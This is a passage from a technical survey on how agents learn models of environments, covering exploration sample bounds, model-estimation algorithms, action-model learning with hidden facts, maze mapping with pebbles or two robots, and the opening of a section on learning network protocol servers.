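Later in 2020, researchers found bounds that depend less on the length of the episode. The table gives the main term of each bound, again without constants and logarithmic factors. It uses Zhang and colleagues' scaling, in which the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so ε is a fraction of the maximum total reward.

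| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H³S²A/ε² |
| *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* | H²S²A/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | S²A/ε² |
| Lower bound | S²A/ε² |

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) adapts an algorithm from 1994. The agent tries to reduce its error about the value of every policy under every reward, rather than learning to reach one state at a time. Zhang and colleagues' bound depends on the episode length H only through logarithms, so longer episodes make exploration little harder. Part of the improvement comes from assuming that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode, which makes the problem easier, whereas Jin and colleagues allow them to change at every step.

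Zhang and colleagues also ignore some states that earlier methods had to sample. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step episode has a one in ten million chance of taking the agent to a state that it can't leave until the episode ends. The agent enters this state about once in 10,000 episodes and then stays for hundreds of steps, so it spends an average of 0.05 steps per episode there. That average is equivalent to one step every 20 episodes, but a method that requires data in proportion to it typically has to run for thousands of episodes to get any. Ignoring the state lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0001 of the maximum, because that is the chance of entering it in an episode.

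Even the lower bound can be a large number. With 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, S²A/ε² is five million episodes.

### Good enough for planning, or accurate everywhere

Jin and colleagues prove that the empirical model predicts the total reward of every policy to within ε, whatever the goal. They also note that the estimated transition probabilities need not be close to the true ones in states the agent can hardly reach, so an agent can meet the guarantee without recovering the transition system. A robot that can hardly ever reach the top of the ramp could plan almost perfectly without knowing what happens when it climbs from there.

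An accurate model does guarantee good plans. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that if every row of the model has an error of at most ε, the best plan in the model falls short of the best real plan by at most a constant times ε/(1−γ)². The discount factor γ makes each step's reward count for slightly less than the previous one's. With γ = 0.99, dividing by (1−γ)² multiplies the error by 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only when the model is very accurate.

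Tarbouriech and colleagues make the accuracy of the model the agent's objective. For each state and action, they measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the next states. The agent can then try to minimise either the average or the largest of these errors.

After T trials of an action in a state, the expected error is at most about c/√T, where c is the sum of √(p(1−p)) over the possible next states and p is the probability of each. The constant c measures how random the action is. For climbing, c is 0.6 from the lower three positions and 1 from the top, where two outcomes are equally likely. For waiting, c is 0 because the outcome is certain.

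Suppose that nobody returns the robot to the bottom between episodes, and that it climbs on every move for a million moves. On average, it collects the following data:

| Position | Climbs from there | Error, c/√T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 899,000 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 0.024 |

The largest error is about 37 times the smallest. The robot can't use its surplus trials at the top instead of the bottom, because it has to climb through the lower positions to get there.

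Worst-case accuracy is not always a sensible aim. Tarbouriech and colleagues mention the "noisy TV" problem, in which a single very random and otherwise uninteresting action takes up most of the agent's time. Someone who wants the complete transition system has to accept this, because the television's behaviour is part of the system.

### FW-Modest

Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, FW-Modest, was the first for this problem with a proven bound on the number of samples. At the start of each episode, it estimates how random each action is and works out where extra visits would reduce the error most. It then plans a policy that makes such visits, follows it for a while and repeats the process. (FW stands for Frank–Wolfe, an optimisation method that approaches a solution through a series of simpler problems.)

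After n steps, the main part of FW-Modest's error is proportional to 1/√n. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that acts at random achieves the same rate, because it keeps returning to every state. FW-Modest's advantage is a smaller constant in front of 1/√n, which can still save many steps.

They calculated the ideal pattern of visits for FW-Modest and for MaxEnt, a method that tries to visit everything equally often, and compared the errors after two million samples. In a five-state "wheel of fortune", the average error was 0.00051 for FW-Modest and 0.00100 for MaxEnt. In a chain of 12 states where some actions send the agent to a random state, it was 0.0029 for FW-Modest and 0.0042 for MaxEnt. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, MaxEnt would need about four times as many samples to match FW-Modest's error on the wheel and about twice as many on the chain.

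These figures assume that each method's best distribution of visits is known in advance. When the agents had to learn it as they went, FW-Modest did worse than Weighted-MaxEnt, a rule of thumb from the same paper that aims for broad coverage but favours the more random actions. FW-Modest's theory also requires every policy to keep the agent moving through the whole environment. This is a strong condition, since a policy of always waiting on the ramp would violate it.

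### κ-Explorer

Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *κ-Explorer*, focus on the worst-case error. If the agent spends a fraction d of its time on a given action in a given state, the error there is proportional to c/√d. The agent tries to minimize the largest of these ratios.

The largest ratio is awkward to optimise directly, because a small change in the visits can change which ratio is largest. κ-Explorer therefore gives the agent an artificial reward of (c/√d)^κ for each visit, where κ is a whole number. Suppose two actions are equally random, and the agent has spent 90% of its time on one and 1% on the other. The reward for the less-visited action is then about 9.5 times as large with κ = 1, 90 times as large with κ = 2, and about six billion times as large with κ = 10.

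The agent doesn't know c or the transition probabilities, so it uses a high estimate of c and considers every model that is plausible given its data. It looks for the combination of model and policy that would earn the most artificial reward, follows that policy for one episode, and then updates its estimates. Episodes get longer over time, with the length of the nth episode proportional to n².

Gu and colleagues prove that the largest ratio approaches a value close to the best possible, and that the remaining gap shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps. This is how quickly the agent learns to distribute its visits. The model's errors still shrink as 1/√t.

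The gap between the final value and the best possible one depends on κ. If the best pattern of visits spends at least one step in 10,000 on each action in each state, then by their formula κ = 97 is enough to bring the largest ratio within about 22% of the optimum. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that every action is at least slightly random, which isn't true of waiting on the ramp.

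Considering every plausible model takes a lot of computation. In *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026), Gu, Mitra and Javidi have the agent plan with a single model instead. The agent starts with a small imaginary count for every possible next state (one half is a common choice), adds its real observations, and uses the resulting proportions as its model.

The agent also uses the counts to calculate its uncertainty about each action as (1 − Σμ²)/(β + 1), where μ is the estimated probability of each next state and β is the total count, both real and imaginary. On the ramp, an action the robot has never tried has an uncertainty of 0.25. After 100 attempts to climb from the bottom, 10 of them successful, the uncertainty about climbing there is about 0.002. The artificial reward is this uncertainty raised to the power κ. The t^(−1/3) rate still holds, but the proof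 also assumes that small errors in the model cause only small errors in predicted visits.

Gu and colleagues tested the Bayesian version on three standard control problems, which they had divided into finitely many states and made random. They ran each method 20 times.

| Problem | States | Actions | Moves | Average moves per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | 5 | 100,000 | 200 |
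| Mountain Car | 112 | 3 | 300,000 | 893 |
| Taxi | 400 | 6 | 100,000 | 42 |

These budgets are small for the size of the problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, 42 trials estimate a single probability only to within about 0.21 at 95% confidence, and 200 trials to within about 0.1. An agent also can't spread its moves evenly across the states. A pendulum under random pushes keeps swinging through the bottom and rarely slows down near the top, so the upright states have the worst estimates.

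With the largest budgets, the Bayesian κ-Explorer had a lower worst-case error than all five competing methods on all three problems. These methods included random actions, MaxEnt and two methods from Tarbouriech and colleagues. The result held for every tested value of κ, from 1 to 100.

Although in theory a large κ is better, moderate values on Pendulum sometimes reduced the error faster than the highest value, κ = 100, or ended with a lower error. Gu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a very high κ may use the strongest pushes to rush to the least-known upright states, without trying gentler pushes on the way.

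## A light switch whose lamp is in another room

Even when an agent's actions are deterministic, the agent may not see all their effects at the time. Bolander and colleagues give the example of a house with two rooms, where a switch in the left room controls a lamp in the right room. The agent always knows which room it is in, but it can see the switch only from the left room and the lamp only from the right room.

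The agent has two actions. Moving takes it to the other room. Flipping changes the position of the switch, or does nothing if the agent is in the right room. If the agent starts in the left room with the switch and the lamp both off, four states can occur:

| State | What the agent sees | What it cannot see | Flip | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left room, switch off | lamp off | B | D |
| B | left room, switch on | lamp on | A | C |
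| C | right room, lamp on | switch on | C | B |
| D | right room, lamp off | switch off | D | A |

The four views are different, so the agent can map these states in the same way as fully visible ones. If it alternates between flipping and moving, it makes all eight transitions in eight actions and ends up where it started. This assumes that the agent knows each view belongs to a single state. If it doesn't, it has to use longer sequences of actions to check that the same view always leads to the same results.

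The finished map matches the real transition system state for state, which meets the strictest standard for recovering a system, but the agent still doesn't know when the lamp comes on.

### Wirings that no experiment can tell apart

If the circuit also contains a movement detector, the lamp lights only when the switch is on and someone is in the right-hand room. The lamp then stays off when the agent flips the switch and comes on when the agent enters that room. Bolander and colleagues also describe a circuit in which the switch works backwards while the agent is in the left-hand room and normally while it is in the right-hand room. The table shows what the lamp does under each wiring.

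| What the agent sees | Direct wiring | Movement detector | Reversed switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| left room, switch off | off | off | on |
| left room, switch on | on | off | off |
| right room, lamp on | on | on | on |
| right room, lamp off | off | off | off |

The three circuits differ only in the first two rows, where the agent cannot see the lamp. Each action leads from row to row in the same way under all three circuits. Any sequence of actions therefore takes the agent through the same rows and shows it the same things, which makes the three models behaviourally equivalent.

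Other models fit as well. Each view leaves one fact open, the state of either the lamp or the switch. Any way of filling in the four gaps agrees with every observation, so there are 2^4 = 16 such models with four states each. Bolander and colleagues report that preferring simpler descriptions would not single out the right one.

The gap in the agent's knowledge limits what it can plan. To light the lamp, it has to flip the switch in the left room and then move to the right room, because it cannot be sure that flipping the switch is enough. If it has to light the lamp and stay in the left room, it has no plan that it knows will work. A keyhole between the rooms would solve the problem, since the agent could watch the lamp while flipping the switch.

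### A door that takes two knocks to open

Bolander and Gierasimczuk's theorem about deterministic actions requires the agent to observe every fact. An agent cannot learn exactly how an action controls a fact it never observes, but it can sometimes learn a good deal about that fact.

Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with a door that starts closed and opens only after two knocks. A third knock closes it again. An agent that keeps knocking sees the door closed, closed, open, closed, closed, open, and so on.

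The first knock leaves the door closed and the second opens it. The agent knows that the system is deterministic, so if the door had been in the same state both times, the two knocks would have had the same result. The door must therefore have two closed states that differ in something the agent cannot see. The hidden fact is whether anyone has knocked since the door last closed.

Suppose the agent also knows that only two yes/no facts describe the door, one it always sees (whether the door is closed) and one it never sees. There can then be at most four states, and the agent can work out how they are connected:

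- One state is too few, because the door is sometimes closed and sometimes open.
- Two states are too few, because a knock on the closed door would need two different outcomes.
- With three states, a knock on the open door must lead back to the first closed state. If it led to the second, the door would open again after one more knock.
- A fourth state would have no way in, so the agent would never reach it.

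The agent can establish all this with four knocks. It then knows that the door will always take two knocks to open, but it never learns the value of the hidden fact. The fact might be true before the first knock and false after it, or the other way round, and it might have either value while the door is open. These 2 × 2 = 4 versions all predict the same observations.

The conclusion depends on how many facts are allowed. A third fact would allow up to eight states, so the door could follow the pattern for a couple of rounds and then do something else.

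### A box that is transparent only when full

In another of Bolander and colleagues' examples, the agent recovers the rule completely. A single action fills a box if it is empty and empties it if it is full. The box is opaque when empty. When it is full, the weight of its contents presses a switch that turns on a light inside, and the walls become transparent.

An agent that has only ever seen the opaque box cannot tell whether it is full or empty. It uses the action once and sees a full box. Since a given state always looks the same, an opaque box must be empty. The agent uses the action again, the box turns opaque, and the agent now knows the whole rule.

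This reasoning works because the box has only two states and two appearances, so once the agent has matched one state to one appearance, only one match remains. In the house, three facts allow eight conceivable states, but there are only four views. Each view fits two of these states, and no state fits more than one view, so identifying the room and the lamp in one view doesn't narrow down another. The box would also be ambiguous if its bulb could burn out, because a full box might then be opaque.

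### What the agent will see and what it can infer

Bolander and colleagues distinguish two goals for a learner. *Explicit knowledge* covers what the agent will directly observe after an action, given only what it observes now. *Implicit knowledge* also includes anything it can infer from its earlier actions and observations. An agent with only explicit knowledge knows that knocking on the closed door only sometimes opens it, whereas the two-knock rule is implicit knowledge.

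Explicit knowledge helps in dealing with people who have not had the same experiences. In the paper's example, Agnes borrows a summer house and discovers that a switch controls the light in the next room. Her friend Bertram arrives later, when the light is on and the door between the rooms is closed. Agnes realises that he cannot see the light, so she tells him that it is on and which switch controls it.

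The algorithm for explicit knowledge takes a list of observed transitions, each recording what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. For each action, the algorithm groups the transitions by their final observation and records which earlier observations can lead to it. It leaves open any fact that the agent could not see afterwards.

If the list includes every possible transition, the algorithm provably produces a correct graph of the observations, with one node for each. For the two rooms, this graph has the same shape as the real system. For the door, the graph has only two nodes, and knocking on the closed door has two possible outcomes even though the real door is deterministic.

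The algorithm for implicit knowledge uses whole sequences of actions and observations, all beginning in the same state. It has three steps.

1. For each sequence, it lists every way of filling in the facts that the agent could not see. It drops a version if the same action leads from the same state to two different states, or if one state gives two different observations.
2. It takes one version of each sequence, making sure that they all start in the same state, and merges them into a model. It keeps the model if it is still deterministic.
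3. It runs all the remaining models in parallel. The agent knows a fact if the fact has the same value in every model.

For the door, there are four versions after the first knock, four after the second, eight after the third and four after the fourth. The last four are the four ways of labelling the hidden fact.

By running the models in parallel, the agent can tell the two closed states apart. Before the first knock, the hidden fact is true in two of the models and false in the other two. The knock switches its value in all four. An agent that recorded only "the hidden fact may be true or false" would make the same entry before and after the knock, and would lose track of when the door would open.

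Bolander and colleagues prove that this algorithm recovers the system up to behavioural equivalence if it receives every sequence of 2^(2|P|) actions from the starting state, where |P| is the number of facts. This is a finite amount of data, so the learner can also detect that it has finished.

### Eighteen billion billion sequences

The length 2^(2|P|) comes from comparing two models. Suppose both start in their initial states and follow the same sequence of actions. Each has at most 2^|P| states, so together they can be in at most 2^|P| × 2^|P| = 2^(2|P|) pairs of states. If some sequence of actions leads the models to predict different observations, the shortest such sequence never passes through the same pair twice, because removing the actions between the two visits would make it shorter. Its length is therefore at most the number of pairs.

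The door has two facts and one action, so the theorem requires a single sequence of 16 knocks. The house has three facts and two actions, so the theorem requires 2^64 sequences of 64 actions each. This is about 18 billion billion sequences, and an agent performing a billion actions a second would need about 37,000 years to complete them.

Much shorter sequences, of 15 actions each, are enough to reveal any difference between two models with eight states each. The two models can be treated as a single machine with 16 states, and any two distinguishable states of a machine with r states can be separated by a sequence of at most r − 1 inputs. This reduces the data to 2^15 = 32,768 sequences, or about half a million actions. Methods that choose each sequence based on earlier results can use far fewer.

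The theorem also assumes that somebody has already collected the sequences. Since they all begin in the starting state, an agent that collects them itself needs a reset or another way to return to that state. Without a reset, it must also recognise the starting state when it gets there. This can be difficult because different states can look the same, as the knocking door does before and after the first knock.

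### Tracking every state and model that fit

Amir and Chang (2008), in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, developed a method that works with whatever data the agent has. It tracks every pair of a state and a model that together fit the observations so far. After each action, it updates the state in each pair according to that pair's model. After each observation, it deletes any pairs inconsistent with what the agent observed.

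They give the example of a locked door and three keys, only one of which opens it. The agent knows that the door is locked but not which key is right, so it begins with three pairs, one for each key. After it tries the first key, the door is unlocked according to one model and still locked according to the other two. If the agent sees that the door is unlocked, one pair remains. If it sees that the door is still locked, two remain.

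After any number of steps, the surviving pairs are exactly those consistent with the data. If the method started with all the wirings of the two-room house, it would never delete the direct wiring or the movement detector.

The difficulty is the number of pairs of model and state. With three facts, there are eight states and 8^8 deterministic rules for each action. Two actions give 8^16 models, and each can go with any of the eight states, which makes about two million billion pairs. Amir and Chang therefore represent the pairs as the solutions of a logical formula. No type of formula is compact in every case, but theirs can stay compact if the actions are simple enough.

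One of the fast algorithms handles actions that always succeed and are unconditional, meaning that whether an action makes a fact true, makes it false or leaves it alone doesn't depend on the state. For these actions, the formula splits into a separate part for each fact, which records the possible explanations for that fact's current value. The algorithm processes each new step in time proportional to the length of the formula, which stops growing if the agent observes every fact at least once every k steps, for some fixed k.

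Amir and Chang also work through an example with two rooms and a lamp, in which the agent does learn that the switch lights the lamp. The agent walks to the lamp and sees that it is off, walks back, turns the switch on, and returns to find the lamp lit. At the start, turning on the switch could have any of three effects on each of three facts (the agent's location, the switch and the lamp), which gives 27 possible rules. After turning it on, the agent sees that the switch is on and that it is still in the same room, which leaves six rules. Seeing the lamp lit leaves two, which differ only in whether turning on the switch has no effect on the agent's location or puts the agent in the room where it already was.

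The agent can reach this conclusion because it knows from the start what walking does. If walking cannot affect the lamp, there is no movement detector. The restriction to simple actions would also rule out a detector, because walking would then light the lamp in some states and not in others. Either way, the agent relies on an assumption about walking instead of watching the lamp come on.

The experiments in the paper also use a milder kind of partial observability. At each step, the learner sees ten randomly chosen facts out of a total that ranges from 19 to 250, depending on the problem. An agent in the left room would then sometimes see the lamp, and could eventually rule out the detector. In the house of Bolander and colleagues, the lamp is never visible from the left room. They note that most research on learning actions in partially observable environments hides facts at random, and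 so doesn't address how to learn what the agent can observe in each state.

Amir and Chang's method can handle large problems. On a 209-fact version of Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, it processed 1,000 random actions in 2.2 seconds and took another 42 seconds to extract a model. The preconditions it learned were often inaccurate because the data contained no failed actions.

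### Hidden facts that limit what an agent can do

A learner can discover hidden facts even if it never observes the state. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) describes SIFT, a system that receives only lists of successfully completed actions. In one example, a robot picks up a package, moves to another cell of a grid, drops the package and picks it up again.

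SIFT tests guesses about which actions change a hidden fact. It assumes that an action never makes a fact true if it is already true, or false if it is already false, so successive changes to a fact must alternate. One guess might be that picking up and dropping a package both change some fact about it. The sequence "pick up, drop, pick up" fits this guess if picking up makes the fact true and dropping makes it false. SIFT has then discovered the fact that the robot is holding the package. Another guess might be that only picking up changes the fact. The two pick-ups would then have to change it in opposite directions, but each action has a fixed effect, so SIFT rejects this guess.

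These checks are quick enough for problems such as the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with hundreds of thousands of states and transitions. But SIFT relies on detailed action descriptions. An entry such as "pick up package 1 in cell 3" reveals where the package was.

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) shows that entries as brief as "right", "up", "pick up" and "drop" can be enough if the robot sees its own position, how the cells are arranged and whether there is a package in its current cell. As with the lamp, it can see a package only from the right place. If no cell holds more than one package, the paper's algorithm can learn the correct model, including whether the robot is holding a package, which it never observes. The proof requires a strongly connected environment and sufficiently varied data. It also requires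 that the hidden facts not depend on one another in a circle, so that the algorithm can work them out one at a time.

Their algorithm succeeds partly because they count a model as correct if it allows exactly the same sequences of actions as the real environment. Whether the robot is holding a package matters because it cannot drop a package it doesn't have, but the lamp doesn't affect what the agent can do. By this standard, the direct wiring and the movement detector are equally correct.

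The learner in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) is trained on sequences of images. It fits a model of what the actions do together with a model of how states look, and chooses the combination that makes the recorded data most likely. Two wirings that predict the same images fit them equally well, so the learner cannot tell from the images alone how the lamp works. But each training sequence also comes with a description of its final state. If a sequence ended just after the agent flipped the switch, and its description included the lamp, that description would serve the same purpose as the keyhole.

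## A maze of identical rooms

In the two-room house, each view belongs to a single state. Mapping is harder when many states look identical. *Adventure*, a text-based computer game from the 1970s, has two mazes of this kind. Every room in a maze has the same description, and a player who goes north and then south may not return to the same room. According to the Inform 7 Handbook, a guide to writing such games, the traditional way to map these mazes is to drop an object in each room. If the objects are all different, they work as room labels.

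Bender and colleagues studied a general version of this problem, in which the explorer is a robot with a single pebble. The maze has n rooms, each with d exits numbered from 1 to d. Without the numbers, nobody could describe a route, even with a map. The passages are one-way, but the robot can get from any room to any other. The robot must draw a map that matches the maze up to a renaming of the rooms, and its efficiency is measured by the number of moves it makes.

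### Why walking alone reveals nothing

If every room has two exits, the robot sees a room with two exits wherever it goes. It would see the same thing in a maze with only one room, where both exits lead back in. All mazes with two exits per room are therefore behaviourally equivalent for a robot that can only walk.

Knowing the number of rooms doesn't solve the problem. With two rooms, exit 1 might always lead to the other room and exit 2 back to the same one, or the reverse, and the robot couldn't tell which. *Simple Agents Learn to Find Their Way* (Chalopin, Das and colleagues, 2012) explains that the most an agent can learn by walking around a graph is the smallest graph that would produce the same observations. For identical rooms, this is the one-room maze, which the robot could have drawn without exploring. The paper also reports that even with two-way passages, an agent without markers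 may need as much information in advance as it takes to store the whole map.

A pebble gives the robot two new actions, dropping it and picking it up, and one new observation, whether the pebble is in the current room. Mazes that were behaviourally equivalent can now produce different results. For example, in a ring of rooms where both exits always lead to the next room, the robot can find the number of rooms by dropping the pebble and counting its moves until it reaches the pebble again.

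### A combination lock with 20 rooms

Labels also affect how long exploration takes. One version of Yannakakis's combination lock has 20 rooms with two exits each. In each of the first 19 rooms, one exit leads to the next room and the other leads back to the first room. Both exits of the last room also lead there.

If the rooms have labels, greedy search maps the maze in at most 20 × 40 = 800 moves, the number of rooms times the number of passages. If they don't, a robot that chooses exits at random reaches the last room only after 19 correct choices in a row. A run of k successes takes an average of 2(2^k − 1) fair coin tosses, a standard formula that Khare (2024) derives in *Generalization of Arithmetico-Geometric Series and the Expectation Value of a k-Run*. For k = 19, the average is 2^20 − 2 = 1,048,574 moves.

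The two cases have the same passages and differ only in whether the robot can see which room it is in. Without labels, a correct choice looks the same as a wrong one, so the robot can't build on partial progress. In 800 random moves, it would typically get no further than about the tenth room, and even if it reached the last room, it wouldn't know it had.

Choosing exits more cleverly would not help much. Bender and colleagues point out that for any strategy that runs in polynomial time and doesn't mark rooms, there is a combination lock that the strategy will almost certainly fail to explore fully. This depends on the one-way passages. If every passage worked in both directions, a random walk would visit all the rooms in polynomial time on average.

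A pebble in the first room makes the lock easy to open if the robot knows the maze is a combination lock. Each wrong exit takes the robot back to the pebble, so it makes at most one mistake in each room before finding the correct exit. In the worst case it makes 19 mistakes. After each one it walks from the first room to one room further than before, which adds 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 moves. The total is 209 moves instead of about a million.

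### How the robot can lose its pebble

Mapping with a pebble is simple if the passages are two-way and the robot can recognise the door it came in by. In the method Chalopin and colleagues describe, the robot takes an unexplored exit, drops the pebble in the room beyond and walks back. It then checks the rooms already on its map. If it finds the pebble in one of them, the exit leads there; otherwise, the exit leads to a new room.

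With one-way passages, the robot may have no known way back. Bender and colleagues give the example of two combination locks, each leading to the start of the other. Suppose each lock has 20 rooms, and the robot leaves its pebble in one lock and wanders into the other. It now has nothing to mark the identical rooms around it, and a random walk will take about a million moves to get out. Amit Sahai (1998), one of the co-authors, notes in a master's thesis also titled *The Power of a Pebble* that knowing the size of the maze does not help at this point.

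The robot should therefore drop the pebble only when it knows a closed path, a sequence of exits that leads back to the same room. But if it doesn't know how large the maze might be, it can confirm that a path is closed only by dropping the pebble and finding it again.

### Using a limit on the number of rooms

A known upper limit on the number of rooms solves this problem. Suppose the robot knows there are at most 20 rooms, and it takes exit 1 twenty times. Counting the starting room, it has made 21 visits, so it must have visited some room twice. Exit 1 always leads from a given room to the same place, so the robot has been repeating a closed path since its first visit to that room. It can now drop the pebble, keep taking exit 1, and be sure of finding the pebble within 20 moves. The same reasoning applies to any fixed procedure the robot repeats, such as a pattern of exits.

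Once the robot knows a closed path, it can use the pebble to work out which rooms along it are the same. Suppose the exits 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 form a closed path. The robot drops the pebble at the start, follows the path, and finds the pebble after moves 2 and 5, so it was in the same room, A, all three times. On the next round, the robot drops the pebble one move later, in room B, and finds it after move 4. The room after move 3 is neither A nor B, so it is a third room, C. The path therefore runs A, B, A, C, B, A. The robot has mapped three rooms and five of their six passages, leaving only exit 2 of room C unexplored.

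Other patterns lead to other closed paths, each with its own partial map. The robot can't simply join these maps, because it doesn't know which rooms they share.

### Recognising a room

Bender and colleagues solve this with an *orienting procedure*, a fixed routine of moving, dropping the pebble and picking it up. The robot records the steps at which it saw the pebble and always finishes with the pebble in hand. If two runs produce the same record, they ended in the same room (or in rooms that occupy identical positions in a symmetrical maze). The procedure plays the same role as a homing sequence does for machines whose states produce visible outputs.

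If someone gave the robot a working orienting procedure, it could keep a separate map for each result and extend the maps as follows:

1. The robot carries out the procedure. The result tells it which map belongs to its current room. If the result is new, it starts a new map.
2. It follows a route that covers every passage on that map, then goes through one unexplored exit.
3. It repeats these two steps until a result comes up for the second time. Its moves since that result first appeared form a closed path, which covers everything on the corresponding map and at least one new passage.
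4. It uses the pebble to map this closed path, and replaces the old map with the larger one.

The robot can't predict which result will recur, so it follows the full route for every map it comes to. It stops when one of the maps has no unexplored exits. Because the maze is strongly connected, that map must contain every room.

In reality, the robot has to build the orienting procedure as it explores. It starts with an empty procedure, which gives the same result in every room, so the robot treats all rooms as one. To find such mistakes, the robot checks each map against its surroundings before using it.

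The robot could lose its pebble during this check, since a path that is closed on a wrong map may not be closed in the maze. So it first follows the path as many times as the upper limit on the number of rooms. By then it must be going round some closed path, even if the map is wrong. It drops the pebble and follows the path once more. If the pebble isn't there, the map has failed the check, and the robot keeps repeating the path until it finds the pebble. If the pebble is there, the robot maps the path again and compares the two maps.

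A failed check shows that the same result can come from at least two different rooms. The check also distinguishes between those rooms, so the robot adds it to its orienting procedure. The procedure can have at most n different results, so it needs at most n − 1 such additions.

### The cost of using one pebble

Bender and colleagues prove that a robot with one pebble can map any strongly connected maze this way in at most about N²n⁶d² moves, where N is the upper limit it knows on the number of rooms and n is the actual number. N can be much larger than n, but the bound grows with the square of N. If the robot allows for 200 rooms when there are only 20, the bound is 100 times as large as with the exact number.

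For 20 rooms with two exits each, even the exact limit gives about 100 billion moves, far more than the million that a random walk needs to reach the end of the combination lock. The comparison is rough because the bound covers every possible maze and omits a constant factor. But N²n⁶d² grows much more slowly than 2^n. Ignoring the constant, it is smaller from 47 rooms upwards, and for 100 rooms it is 4 × 10^16, while 2^n is about 10^30. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are too slow to be immediately practical, even for mazes of modest size.

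### When the number of rooms is unknown

If the robot doesn't know an upper limit on the number of rooms, it can guess one. It runs the one-pebble method as if there were at most 4 rooms. If this doesn't produce a complete map in the time it should take, the robot squares its guess to 16 and starts again, then goes on to 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. Each failed attempt may leave a pebble behind, so each new guess requires another. Four pebbles are enough for any maze of up to 65,536 rooms, and five are enough for up to about 4.3 billion.

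In general, the robot needs about log log n pebbles (base 2), which is the number of times you must square, starting from 2, to reach n. Doubling the guess each time would require 15 pebbles for 65,536 rooms. Squaring it requires fewer and still keeps the number of moves polynomial, because the final guess is less than n² except in very small mazes.

As with visible states, the robot can tell when it has finished without being told the number of rooms, because its map passes the check and has no unexplored exits. This would not work for a sealed lock with a hidden counter. Knowing a limit on the number of rooms only reduces the time or pebbles the robot needs, whereas software testers need a limit on the number of hidden states to be certain of their result.

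Bender and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can work with substantially fewer pebbles, even if it makes random choices. Their proof builds on an argument in *The Power of Team Exploration* (Bender and Slonim, 1995). Suppose a robot with one pebble usually drops it within the first 100 moves. The robot could start at the beginning of a corridor of 100 rooms, in which both exits always lead onwards, followed by a combination lock of 100 rooms. The end of the lock leads back to the corridor. The robot will probably drop its pebble in the corridor and then have to get through the lock without it, which takes about 10^30 random moves. If the robot waits longer before dropping the pebble, the corridor and the lock can be made longer too.

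A similar trap works against any fixed number of pebbles. If the number grows more slowly than log log n, the robot must leave very long gaps between drops. For any power, such as the tenth, there are moves t after which the robot will probably drop no pebble until move t^10. A lock of slightly more than t rooms, placed after a corridor of about the same length, is then enough to defeat it. Bender and Slonim showed, however, that a robot with a single pebble can map any maze if it is allowed exponential time.

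### Two robots

Bender and Slonim gave the robot a partner instead of pebbles. Their two robots, Lewis and Clark, recognise each other when they are in the same room and coordinate their moves by radio. With high probability, they map any strongly connected maze in at most about d²n⁵ moves, without knowing an upper limit on the number of rooms. For 20 rooms with two exits each, this is about 13 million moves, again ignoring a constant factor.

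To find out where an exit leads, Lewis goes through it and waits. Clark then follows a route through all the rooms already on the map, ending with the exit that Lewis took. If Clark meets Lewis before the end of the route, the exit leads to a known room. If they meet only at the end, it leads to a new one. To recognise where they are after leaving the mapped rooms, the robots make a fixed sequence of moves and note when they are together and when they are apart.

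In this method, Lewis marks a room as a pebble would. But a robot that drops a pebble may have no way back to it. Two robots can always meet again, because Clark can take the same exits as Lewis and catch up. So they can mark a room in unknown territory without first finding a closed path, which is why they don't need to know the size of the maze.

Bender and Slonim conjectured that no fixed number of pebbles would be enough for one robot, even if it knew the number of rooms. Bender and colleagues' one-pebble method disproved this. The later paper also shows that two robots can carry out the log log n method, with Clark acting as the pebble, and concludes in a footnote that a second robot is only as useful as log log n pebbles. If Lewis doesn't find Clark in the expected time, Clark follows Lewis's route, and they start again with a larger guess.

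### Other landmarks and less reliable mazes

Real environments usually have some clues of their own. If rooms have different numbers of exits, the robot can include them in the result of its orienting procedure. Bender and Slonim mention traffic lights, stop signs and railway tracks as landmarks that would help robots map a city. Mapping streets raises another problem, because "turn left" leads to different places depending on which way the robot is facing. Bender and colleagues deal with this by treating each combination of the current and previous junction as a separate state. This gives at most d × n states, so the number of moves remains polynomial.

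Marks can even replace memory. *Recolorable Graph Exploration by an Oblivious Agent with Fewer Colors* (Takahashi, Kanaya and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that remembers nothing from one move to the next and can't tell exits apart by number. It can colour the room it is in and see the colours of the neighbouring rooms. If all passages are two-way, six colours are enough for it to visit every room and return to its starting point. The agent uses the colours to find its way back and to recognise the rooms it has finished with. But without memory it can't draw a map, so this solves the problem of exploration but not of mapping.

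All these methods require marks that stay in place and states that the agent can mark separately. A robot can mark a room by leaving a pebble there, but it can't mark a particular value of a hidden counter that way.

The pebble methods also require each passage to lead to the same place every time. If exit 1 occasionally led somewhere else, taking it 20 times would no longer guarantee that the robot was on a closed path, and the robot could lose its pebble. Bender and colleagues leave open whether their techniques could work with such errors, or more generally in partially observable Markov decision processes. In these processes, hidden states and random outcomes can make the number of trials grow exponentially.

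## Network protocol software that can be restarted

A server is a program that replies to messages from other computers, and its reply often depends on earlier messages. For example, many servers accept a password only after a greeting and don't send data until they have accepted it. A client receives the replies but cannot read the server's record of which login steps are complete, so that record is hidden state.

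Like the rooms in the maze, the server's states have no labels. But every message gets a reply, and the learner can return the server to its initial state at any time by closing the connection and opening a new one. (Machines without such a restart require other methods, based on homing sequences.)

Computer scientists usually model such a server as a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state. For each state and input, the machine gives one output and moves to one next state. The learner therefore observes the outputs of transitions, not the states themselves.

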